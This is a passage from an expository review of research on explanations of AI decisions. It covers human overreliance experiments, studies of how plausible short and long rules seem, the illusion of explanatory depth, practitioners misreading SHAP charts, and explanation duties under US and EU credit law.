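The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the reasoning questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, because when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than the confidence-only group. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught people to rely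 on the AI less.

These explanations gave reasons for only one answer, which is an important simplification. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and only the praise is highlighted, a hurried reader may never reach the complaint. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers. When the AI was unsure, people who saw both sides agreed with it less often than people who saw one side, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different (p = 0.40 or higher on all three tasks). It also didn't help when one of the researchers chose the highlighted passages by hand, so poor highlighting by the software was probably not the main problem.

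*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses these data and finds that people accepted more advice than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only a little. Accepting advice in the wrong cases lowered it far more. For example, if an AI answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, someone who accepts those 84 answers and rejects the other 16 scores 100, while someone who accepts 84 answers at random scores about 73, which is worse than the 84 they would score by accepting everything. An explanation that only makes people more or less willing to follow advice does not help them tell which advice to accept.

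Later overviews are not much more encouraging. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) concludes that experiments have generally failed to confirm that explanations help people follow an AI only when it is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports more mixed results, with explanations sometimes helping a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. Much of this research compares giving an explanation with giving none, so it cannot show whether a simple explanation is better or worse than a full one.

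### Making advice cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people accept wrong advice because checking it is not worth the trouble. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, a person may sensibly skip it. In one earlier experiment, the AI answered questions about a passage and gave written reasons that took about as much effort to read as the passage itself. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

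In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

Highlighting the AI's path made no difference in the easy mazes, where people could see the way out for themselves. It made no clear difference in the medium mazes either, although the researchers had predicted one. In the hard mazes it reduced overreliance and, in an unplanned analysis, made people more accurate. The table shows the results of varying the explanation in the hard mazes.

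| Shown with the AI's chosen exit | People | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | Highest, with written directions |
| Written directions ("left, up, right...") | 85 | No different from nothing |
| Highlighted path | 85 | Lower |
| Highlighted path that stops at the wall | 16 | Lower than with nothing; no clear difference from the full path |
| Highlighted path that turns blue after the wall | 15 | None |

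This is good evidence that simplifying an explanation helps when it makes the explanation easier to check. The highlighted path contained the same steps as the written directions, so it didn't help by leaving anything out. The stopped path did leave out steps, and there is no clear sign that this helped.

The result of zero for the blue path is uncertain because each person saw only three wrong answers in the hard mazes, which gave about 45 chances in total to accept one. Even if those chances were independent, a true rate of 6% could have produced none. Also, to turn the path blue, software must detect that it has crossed a wall, and software that can do this could reject the AI's answer without involving a person. The researchers meant this part of the work to find out how low overreliance could go, and it does suggest that people rarely accept advice they can see is wrong.

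Overreliance depended on reward as well as effort. In a study of 114 people, it was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In another study, 76 participants valued the AI's help more when the maze was hard or the explanation was simple.

Most explanations of machine learning models don't let people verify an answer as they could verify a path through a maze, by following it to the exit without crossing a wall. A list of influential facts, for example, cannot prove that a borrower will repay. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much easier than working it out. Zhang, in a thesis on AI support for high-stakes decisions, found that people relied too much on AI, especially in difficult decisions, and that common explanations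 based on influential features did not effectively prevent this. Both findings are consistent with the idea that such explanations are simple to read but do not help anyone check the answer.

A false explanation can even be the easiest kind to check. Two of the lender's approved applicants have high incomes, high debts and a guarantor. If the stated reason is "income above 40,000", the loan officer can confirm that income from a payslip in seconds and move on. But the approval depends on the guarantor, and the explanation gives the officer no reason to examine the guarantor's signature.

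### Leaving a gap on purpose

Another way to reduce overreliance is to push people to think about the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and Malaya (2021) tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing, in an experiment with 199 people. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's advice. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance significantly more than two ordinary ways of showing an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the designs made people accept less of the AI's correct advice.

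The standard experiment makes people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, which is itself one of the remedies. In the dropout experiment, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to abandon it. Experiments with this design may underestimate how often office staff follow wrong advice when they see the AI's answer as soon as they open a file.

Leaving out part of an explanation can make people think, because they have to supply the rest. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) discusses a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, which examined such partial explanations as a way to reduce overreliance on AI. People engaged with the task when they felt able to reason it through themselves, and relied on the AI's suggestion when they did not.

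The highlighted path was most useful in the hardest mazes because it spared people much of the checking. A partial explanation leaves the checking to the reader, so it should work best on problems the reader could nearly solve alone. Readers are also supposed to notice the gap in a partial explanation, whereas the income rule gives an applicant no sign that anything is missing. The people Xuan and colleagues interviewed about credit card scores rarely noticed such gaps by themselves.

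Researchers have mostly tested these methods in single sessions. De Jong warns that people may learn to click past repeated prompts without thinking, as they do with security warnings. Zhang's experiments are consistent with this warning, since people became more prone to overreliance after working with the AI repeatedly.

### Wrong explanations of right advice

The highlighted path through a wall helped people because it accurately explained the AI's wrong answer, which exposed the mistake. A simplified explanation can fail by misrepresenting the reasons behind a correct answer.

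*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice in tutoring, summarises earlier work in which participants saw correct advice with a flawed explanation. Most did not immediately doubt the advice but tried to reconcile the explanation with it. Misleading images were often more persuasive than errors in the text, and the two could reinforce each other. Participants were more likely to question the AI's decision when the image and the text contradicted each other.

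This tolerance can be harmless to the decision itself. Suppose the lender's model approves a woman with a low income and a guarantor, but the officer knows only the income rule. An officer who assumes there is a good reason for the approval will approve her, as the full model did. But to make the rule fit, the officer may invent an exception, for instance that the lender is lenient with younger applicants. The officer's mental model is then worse, even though the decision was correct, and the officer may apply the invented exception to the next case.

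Counting correct decisions will miss some bad explanations. If people follow correct advice whatever explanation comes with it, a false explanation and a true one can produce the same score until the AI makes a mistake. To tell them apart, experimenters have to include wrong advice as well, and preferably ask people to predict what the AI will do next.

### Warning people that the AI may be biased

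In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that describe a model's faults instead of its reasons. They asked 48 people in the US, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, to grant or deny parole to people with criminal records. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was against one racial group and which facts contributed to the bias. The recommendations were right half the time and the charts showed random values, so neither could help anyone judge a particular case.

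Accuracy hardly changed. It was 60.2% when people decided alone, 59.4% with recommendations and 59.8% with the charts. People agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, which was not a significant difference. With the charts, the gap between each person's accuracy on Black and white candidates was significantly smaller than when people decided alone, and so was the gap between their accuracy on men and on women. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

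There is a simpler explanation. People made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and a gap calculated from few decisions is large by chance. For someone who is equally accurate on both groups, the expected gap is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the person's accuracy and $n$ is the number of decisions about each group. The last column of the table uses $p = 0.6$ and values of 4, 8 and 16 for $n$.

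| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected with no bias at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 28 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 20 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate as chance gaps would. The improvement in fairness may therefore come entirely from counting more decisions. Daish and colleagues judged from a simulation run before the study that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly, but the figures suggest that they did.

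The same problem may also affect their finding that the charts made people right more often when they denied parole (63% of the time, compared with 45% when they decided alone). Half of the candidates had gone on to reoffend, so people who are right 60% of the time overall must, taken together, be right in more than half of their denials. An average of 45% is hard to explain unless people who denied nobody were counted as zero, and people are more likely to deny nobody when they make eight decisions than when they make 32.

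There is clearer evidence that the charts made the system harder to use. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the system scored 75.8 when people worked alone, 72.8 with recommendations and 65.2 with the charts. The fall from 72.8 to 65.2 was significant. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. People in an earlier trial had struggled with the part of the chart that showed the practical effect of each fact. Daish and colleagues kept that part and added an introductory video, so they did not test whether a simpler chart would be easier to use and to read correctly.

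## Studies of which explanations people find convincing

It matters which explanations people accept, because an officer who finds the stated reason for an approval convincing has little cause to look further. Most programs that learn if-then rules or decision trees favour small ones, partly to avoid fitting chance patterns and partly because their designers assume that people prefer them. Some rule-learning researchers have long objected that users often do not accept the smallest model.

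### What the early objections rested on

In the most direct case, a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree program because they found them too short, according to Fürnkranz and colleagues. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which gives every input a weight and lists the evidence for a diagnosis separately from the evidence against it. They may have liked seeing both sides as much as seeing more evidence, so the result does not isolate the effect of length. Ten years later, Gamberger and Lavrač kept the short rules but added "supporting factors", other traits that differ strongly between the groups the rules distinguish. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions, although the predictions did not depend on them.

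The debate over one-level trees, which test a single attribute, was about accuracy. Holte (1993) found that, on commonly used data sets, such trees were only slightly less accurate than those of C4.5, the program that Craven and Shavlik later compared with TREPAN. Elomaa (1994), in *In Defense of C4.5*, replied that the difference was small but significant, and pointed out several deficiencies of classifiers with limited complexity. Elomaa's abstract describes comparisons of accuracy and mentions no test with users. The paper is evidence that testing one attribute can be too little for good predictions, but it doesn't show that people reject such trees.

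In 2000 Pazzani wrote that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that affects comprehensibility. Huysmans, Piltaver, Lage and their colleagues have since shown that larger models can slow people down or lead them into mistakes, but their experiments also showed that the format of the model and the kind of question people had to answer mattered. Pazzani and colleagues found in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules whose conditions pointed in the expected direction. Even a short rule can fail to do this, for example by counting high debt in a loan applicant's favour.

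Freitas's 2013 position paper compares several types of classifier and describes drawbacks of measuring comprehensibility by size alone. The paper is an argument about how to judge models and does not establish that people reject small ones.

In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson showed 100 students pairs of models and asked which they found more understandable. The students favoured larger models for data about employment contracts, which the researchers expected them to know something about, and smaller models for data about fitting contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps make a decision easier to follow when the subject is familiar and harder when it is not. This is plausible, but they used only one data set of each kind, so another difference between the two could explain the result. The students also only gave opinions, and people can find a model understandable but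 still make mistakes when applying it.

Of all these works, then, only Kononenko's gives a clear case of people rejecting models for being too short.

### Short and long rules of equal quality

A longer rule can cover the same cases as a shorter one, with the same accuracy. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants. A rule that also lists tusks, big ears, grey skin and great weight picks out the same animals, but gives a much better idea of what an elephant is. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that people would find fuller rules like this more plausible, and tested this in five online experiments published in 2019. The 390 participants, from the US, the UK and Canada, made 2,958 judgements at seven US cents each.

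In the main experiment, people saw a short rule and a long one, both machine-learned, and said which was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. Participants did not know that the two rules covered the same or a similar number of cases and, in most pairs, were about equally reliable. The researchers chose topics that participants could understand but could not judge from memory, and told participants that they need not check the facts. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

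The table shows how strongly a rule's extra length correlated with its plausibility. Kendall's τ runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people tended to find the longer rule more plausible.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Kendall's τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
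| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.84 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four domains, and they preferred longer ones in two. This is good evidence against the assumption that shorter rules are automatically more convincing, but weaker evidence that longer ones are. The largest effect comes from only ten pairs of mushroom rules, each judged 25 times. The researchers treated all the judgements as independent, but 25 opinions about the same pair are not, so one or two odd pairs could account for much of the result. For example, someone who thinks smell is a poor way to test a mushroom would choose the longer rule in the anise pair whatever its length.

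The rules also described mushrooms and cities, not a black-box model. Readers probably use the same beliefs about the world when they judge an explanation of a model, but the experiment did not test this.

### Whether the preference for length is a mistake

Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for the cause of the preference in known errors of reasoning. The most famous is the conjunction fallacy. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the feminist bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

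$$P(F \wedge B \mid L) \le P(B \mid L)$$

Here $B$ means that Linda is a bank teller, $F$ means that she is an active feminist, and $L$ is her description. Adding that she is an active feminist made the claim less probable but a better fit with her description.

The Linda problem is only loosely comparable to rules, because Linda's extra detail is part of the claim itself, whereas a rule's extra condition is part of the "if". If every foul-smelling mushroom is poisonous, then every foul-smelling mushroom with a white veil is poisonous too. Adding a condition can therefore remove exceptions to a rule but cannot add any. Participants who did not know that the researchers had matched the rules could reasonably have guessed that the longer one was more cautious, so preferring it was not necessarily a fallacy.

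A misreading of "and" is a more convincing explanation for the preference for longer rules. When someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, each guest need only be one or the other. A person who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition adds cases, when it excludes some. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on cities and mushrooms with an entry quiz on the logical meaning of "and". The preference disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) and shrank for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). But the share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who passed may have differed from the original participants in other ways, such as care or education, so the result does not prove that the misreading caused the preference.

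Another experiment showed people how well each rule about films had performed. One pair was:

- English-language films are bad: right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%.
- English-language films released in 2010 are bad: right for 29 of 55 films, or 53%.

The figure for the rule with 995 films is more reliable than the nearly equal figure for the rule with 55. By the usual calculation, their margins of error are about 3 and 13 percentage points. Participants responded to the percentage (τ = 0.24) but showed no significant response to the number of films (τ = −0.08). Longer rules tend to fit fewer cases, so they can more easily reach a high percentage by luck, and readers who look only at the percentage will then favour them.

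Longer rules may also persuade people by giving them more chances to find a condition that seems relevant. Other participants rated the relevance of each condition or type of condition. People found rules about mushrooms more plausible when the most relevant property scored highly (τ = 0.27), but slightly less plausible when the average across properties was high (τ = −0.11). One condition that seemed relevant could apparently make up for others that didn't. The mushroom relevance ratings came from only 31 people, after the researchers discarded two-thirds of the raters for giving very short justifications. The pattern was clearer for cities, where plausibility rose with both the highest and the average relevance, but it was absent for traffic accidents.

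One known bias could make long rules less convincing. In a 2013 experiment on forensic evidence by Martire and colleagues, weak evidence of guilt made people less inclined to believe the accused was guilty. If the same happens with rules, a lender that adds minor reasons to a refusal letter would make the refusal less convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss this effect but did not test it directly.

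The researchers tested recognition, the tendency to assume that a familiar thing ranks higher. For example, people often guess that Hong Kong has more inhabitants than Chongqing because they have heard of it, although Chongqing has about four times as many. A longer rule is more likely to contain something familiar, which could make it seem more plausible. The researchers estimated familiarity from the links between Wikipedia articles and found no significant relation with plausibility in any of the three domains they checked. These links are a crude measure of what a particular person recognises, so recognition remains a possible explanation, but one with little support.

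### Simple causes and fuller accounts

Psychologists have studied the same preference outside machine learning, and their results are also mixed. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of these studies. In 2007, Lombrozo gave people stories about alien diseases and asked what had caused the symptoms. People generally favoured simpler explanations, but when they knew how common each disease was, they chose the more probable explanation even if it was more complex.

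Johnson and colleagues account for both tendencies with Bayes' rule:

$$P(H \mid E) \propto P(H) \times P(E \mid H)$$

Researchers have proposed that people use simplicity as a sign that an explanation $H$ is likely before the evidence $E$ is considered, $P(H)$, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence, $P(E \mid H)$. Suppose that 100 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers lose their jobs and that ten of those 100 also fall ill. If 20% of the 90 who only lose their jobs default, that makes 18 defaults. If 90% of the ten who also fall ill default, that makes nine. Job loss together with illness fits a default much better, but job loss alone is still twice as likely to be the explanation.

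When people rate written explanations instead of choosing between rival causes, they tend to prefer more detailed ones. Zemla and colleagues (2017) collected answers from websites such as Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Answers that were longer or included more causal mechanisms got higher ratings. Readers may have been rewarding knowledge, though, because someone who knows a subject well can name more causes, and readers also gave higher ratings to writers who seemed expert.

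Lim and Oppenheimer varied the complexity of events by describing them with either one or three details. People were more satisfied with more complex explanations in both cases, but the gain was larger for the complex events. This effect, which they call complexity matching, would give people some reason to distrust a one-line explanation of a decision they believe is complicated. Less reassuringly, Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people preferred concrete explanations to abstract ones and did not rate an explanation lower for including facts with little or no bearing on the event.

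Blom and colleagues tested which explanations people prefer from an AI system that uses logic to infer events, such as a ship fishing illegally. The system's full reasoning is too long for most users, so the researchers wrote three rules that each remove one kind of information, and applied them in turn to produce shorter and shorter explanations. They showed the results to 123 online participants and five industry experts. People generally preferred fuller explanations, but only after the low-level logical steps were removed. They gave lower ratings to explanations that included common sense or background they did not need, and the experts needed less background than the online participants did.

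These explanations contained only information the system had actually used, so a preference for detail could not lead people to false reasons here. Anik and Bunt's participants also preferred more detail, so the preference is not unique to this system. But people's preferences are better evidence of what satisfies them than of what they learn.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often misjudge how much they have learned. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices and natural phenomena, explain them step by step, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. The researchers called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. One suggested reason is that people who can name the parts of a device think they know how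 the parts work together.

Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, repeated the experiment with 51 students and five devices, including a zip and a can opener. Average ratings fell from 4.23 to 3.54 on a seven-point scale. Students lowered their ratings most when they felt their explanation was incomplete, when they thought it lacked big, important parts, and when it contained few causal links. Their judgments of its accuracy made no significant difference once the analysis controlled for these factors. Students who thought they had included the big parts also tended to think they had got them right, so the analysis may not fully separate the effects of the two judgments. Still, the result suggests that sensing missing pieces reduces overestimation more than suspecting errors does.

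Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of an AI model produce the illusion of explanatory depth. Their model combined 100 decision trees to predict whether borrowers would default, using seven facts about each. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with each fact coloured according to its SHAP score, which measures its contribution to the prediction. They could also load more requests or make up their own. They then wrote down how the model worked, took an eight-question test on its predictions and saw their results. A researcher supervised 40 participants, and another 107 took part online.

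| Average self-rated understanding, out of 7 | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised group answered 2.85 questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Writing an explanation significantly lowered the ratings only in the supervised group, which spent almost 11 minutes on it, compared with less than seven for the online group. The online group was more confident in its answers despite scoring lower, and most of its members lowered their ratings only after seeing their results.

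The study shows clearly that people overrated their understanding, but not that the explanations were the main cause. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and seeing them raised that by only 0.42. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the study can't show whether they helped people predict the model's output or made people's self-ratings less accurate. The ratings are also hard to compare with the test results. Someone could honestly claim a 4, which meant understanding which facts matter more than others, and still fail the test, because six of its eight questions required people to place a prediction in one of five narrow ranges.

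Comments from six people who thought aloud help explain how simplification contributed. SHAP gives each fact a single score, which includes a share of the effects that facts have in combination. The participants noticed that facts affected one another, but misjudged how much. Some made up short rules to remember what they had seen, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk. They missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered. Xuan and colleagues found similar false confidence in their 2024 experiment on disease predictions.

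### What makes a false explanation feel complete

An explanation can seem complete because of its form alone. For *How people detect incomplete explanations* (2018), Korman and Khemlani asked 51 people to rate explanations of invented things, such as a machine called a Zindo, so nobody could know whether the explanations were true. On a scale from 1 to 5, explanations with a single step, such as "engaging a pump causes the Zindo to narrow an aperture", averaged 2.71. Chains of two steps, such as one that adds that releasing a valve causes the Zindo to engage the pump, averaged 3.56. Explanations that gave two separate causes of the same effect averaged 3.02, although they contained as many statements as the chains. Chains also scored highest in a second experiment with 50 people.

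People who find an explanation incomplete also tend to think it is poor. Korman and Khemlani cite a correlation of −0.65 between the two judgements in the work by Zemla and colleagues. A bare income rule has one step, so applicants might well find it incomplete. The lender could make it more satisfying by saying that the model refuses people with low incomes because they have little to spare each month and are therefore likely to miss payments. Nothing in the model corresponds to that reasoning, because the model only compares numbers with limits and checks for a guarantor. The true account has two separate routes to approval, and people in the experiments rated that kind of structure as less complete than a chain. A lender that used whichever explanation applicants found most convincing could easily choose the false one.

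## Simplified explanations at work and in credit decisions

People who use explanations in their jobs differ from most volunteers in experiments. They know the subject, have limited time for each case and are accountable for the result. Researchers have closely observed two such groups, data scientists and child-welfare screeners. People refused credit are in a different position, because the law entitles them to a short explanation whether or not it helps them.

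### Data scientists and their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether data scientists could use two popular explanation tools to find faults in a model. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then added those problems to US census data on income. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, just as software often fills in missing ages with the average. A model trained on these data learned to associate being 38 with unusually high income.

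Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored such a model. Six had charts of a generalized additive model, and the other five had SHAP charts of an ensemble of trees. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four questioned the data on age. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

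The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, asking what the scores on three kinds of chart represented. At most 5.6% described the scores accurately for any one kind of chart, and about half did not understand them at all. About two-thirds still rated the model as ready to deploy.

About half of the respondents saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate its readiness significantly lower.

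MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reported that the charts made participants more eager to deploy the models. The study could not show this, because all the participants had charts. Most of those who favoured deployment relied more on intuition and past experience than on the charts, and the model was right about 90% of the time, so many of them might have recommended it without seeing any explanation.

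Researchers can establish that people misread an explanation by watching them work, and people's comments can suggest why. But researchers need a comparison group to establish what those people would have done with a different explanation or with none.

### The missing comparison

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, ran a controlled experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. One group had no built-in explanation tools, two had fixed charts, and two had interactive tools that let them change inputs and compare cases. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions about census data and a model.

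| Explanation tool | People | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None built in | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| Charts of an additive model | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Interactive tool, additive model | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Interactive tool, SHAP | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40% on average. People with tools scored barely higher than that. The group without tools was also more cautious about using the data and model in practice. The researchers reported this comparison, which the 2020 study lacked, without a significance test.

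Kaur and colleagues argue that ready-made explanations encourage people to settle for an answer that seems good enough. Oversimplification alone cannot explain the low scores, because the interactive tools offered far more information than the fixed charts and did not help. People found these tools tiring, and some used them only to confirm what they already believed.

However, the experiment did not really compare explanations with no explanations. The group without tools could write code to produce its own charts, and its members opened an average of 3.1 of the five hints. For at least one question, the hint contained the chart that the other groups saw from the start. The result may therefore have more to do with the benefit of having to work for an explanation, which would fit the laboratory finding that making people think first reduces overreliance. The researchers also chose some wrong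 answers because they looked right on the charts. This is a fair test of whether charts can mislead, but the size of the gap depends on how tempting those answers were.

### Child-welfare screeners

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Colorado who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A team usually spends five to ten minutes on a report. A model gives the team a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Researchers often call this kind of model, a regression, interpretable, but this one was trained on 461 inputs.

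The score alone was not enough for the screeners, who tended to ignore it in a simulated session when it contradicted their own view. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. The researchers then designed several explanations and tried them with 13 of the screeners, using artificial data and real case descriptions with the names changed.

In 91.8% of their case analyses, the screeners found it helpful to see a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered the score. They never listed the model-wide ranking of factors by importance as helpful. They wanted to know about the child in each case and had little interest in how the model worked in general.

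Even the chart they liked confused them at first, because it listed more than 400 factors, many with almost no weight. A child's age appeared once as a number and again as a series of yes-or-no age bands, so one entry for age could seem crucial and another irrelevant. Zytek and colleagues changed the display to show ten factors unless the user asked for more, and they merged the age entries by adding up their contributions. Merging the entries shortened the chart and removed a source of confusion without changing the total.

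One screener saw on the chart that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered the risk score, and could not imagine how that was protective. The researchers had labelled factors "risk" and "protective", as the screeners did, because "positive" and "negative" contributions might mislead them. But the model had only learned to give a lower score when the dates were missing, and the label "protective" wrongly implied that this made the child safer. An accurate explanation of a model can become a false claim about a child when it is put in the user's own terms.

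Zytek and colleagues conclude that clear factors may matter more to such users than a simple model. Their observations support this as an explanation of what confused the screeners, but they did not measure whether clear factors lead to better decisions. The screeners reported relying heavily on the model in 15.6% of analyses, compared with 46.4% for 12 data and social scientists in an earlier trial. Expertise is a likely reason for the difference, but the researchers ran the earlier trial partly to find and fix faults in the display, so the two groups may not have used quite the same tool.

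### Principal reasons for refusing credit in the US

Screeners can ask for another factor or look at the case file, but an applicant turned down by a US lender usually has only the "principal reasons" in the lender's notice. Under the regulation, the lender cannot give "failed to reach the required score" as a reason, so it has to identify a few specific factors behind the score.

With a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor, the official interpretation lets lenders compare an applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The choice of comparison can change them. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for her time in her job and 12 for her level of debt:

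| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 20 | 30 | 10 | 38 | 18 |
| Level of debt | 12 | 25 | 13 | 27 | 15 |

Debt is the main reason by the first method, and time in her job is the main reason by the second. Neither answer is wrong, but she could not tell from the notice which comparison the lender had used.

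A complex model doesn't assign each factor separate points that a lender can compare. The lender can instead use a method such as SHAP to score the factors and report those that counted most against the applicant. SHAP also measures contributions against a reference group, so the lender still has to choose that group.

A list of reasons also doesn't show how the factors combine. An applicant to the lender in the earlier example might have an income of 30,000, a debt of 15,000 and no guarantor. "Income, level of debt, no guarantor" would be an accurate list of reasons for refusing him. But he would not learn from it that a guarantor alone would be enough for approval, or that paying off the debt would make no difference unless his income also rose above 40,000.

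The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has objected to lenders giving generic or false reasons for credit decisions. In a 2022 circular, it said lenders could not use a complex algorithm as an excuse for failing to give specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it said they could not tick the nearest item on the official sample form if that item was not the real reason. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" might be too vague. Circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation.

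These rules protect applicants from false reasons better than from incomplete ones. The three reasons listed above would meet the accuracy requirement, but the applicant would still have to guess what to do next.

### What the EU court requires

European law starts from what the person needs to do with the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts what the credit assessment company told the mobile phone customer in Austria, which was that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this explanation did not enable her to understand her score.

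The information was probably also false. It included a score that showed very good credit, while the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. A longer explanation of the same score would not have helped her.

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna proposed a much fuller account. The company would have to disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. It would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check this information.

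The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the duty to explain an automated decision. It noted that the word for "meaningful" information suggests usefulness in some language versions of the law and relevance, importance or intelligibility in others, and treated these senses as complementary. The explanation is mainly meant to let people give their view of the decision and contest it.

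In its summary of the ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The Court adds that it could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot make a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

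By this standard, the income rule would fail because it is not the procedure the lender applied. The full rule, with its three conditions, would be accurate and concise. A model with hundreds of inputs is much harder to explain this way, and the court set no numerical threshold for how closely a short explanation must match the model.

Telling people how different data would have changed the result suits the court's purpose because it gives them something to check or dispute. But it has the same weaknesses as other counterfactuals, so a company should also state what the example does not show.

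### An illusion of accountability

A company can comply with a duty to explain and still avoid scrutiny. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability" while nobody properly examines the true reasons for a decision. This is partly because one decision can have several correct explanations, and the company chooses which to give.

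In one of their examples, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, been in her job ten years longer and asked to borrow $100,000 less. It does not tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man. The explanation is true, but she cannot tell from it that anything was left out, and neither could a regulator who checked only whether it was correct.

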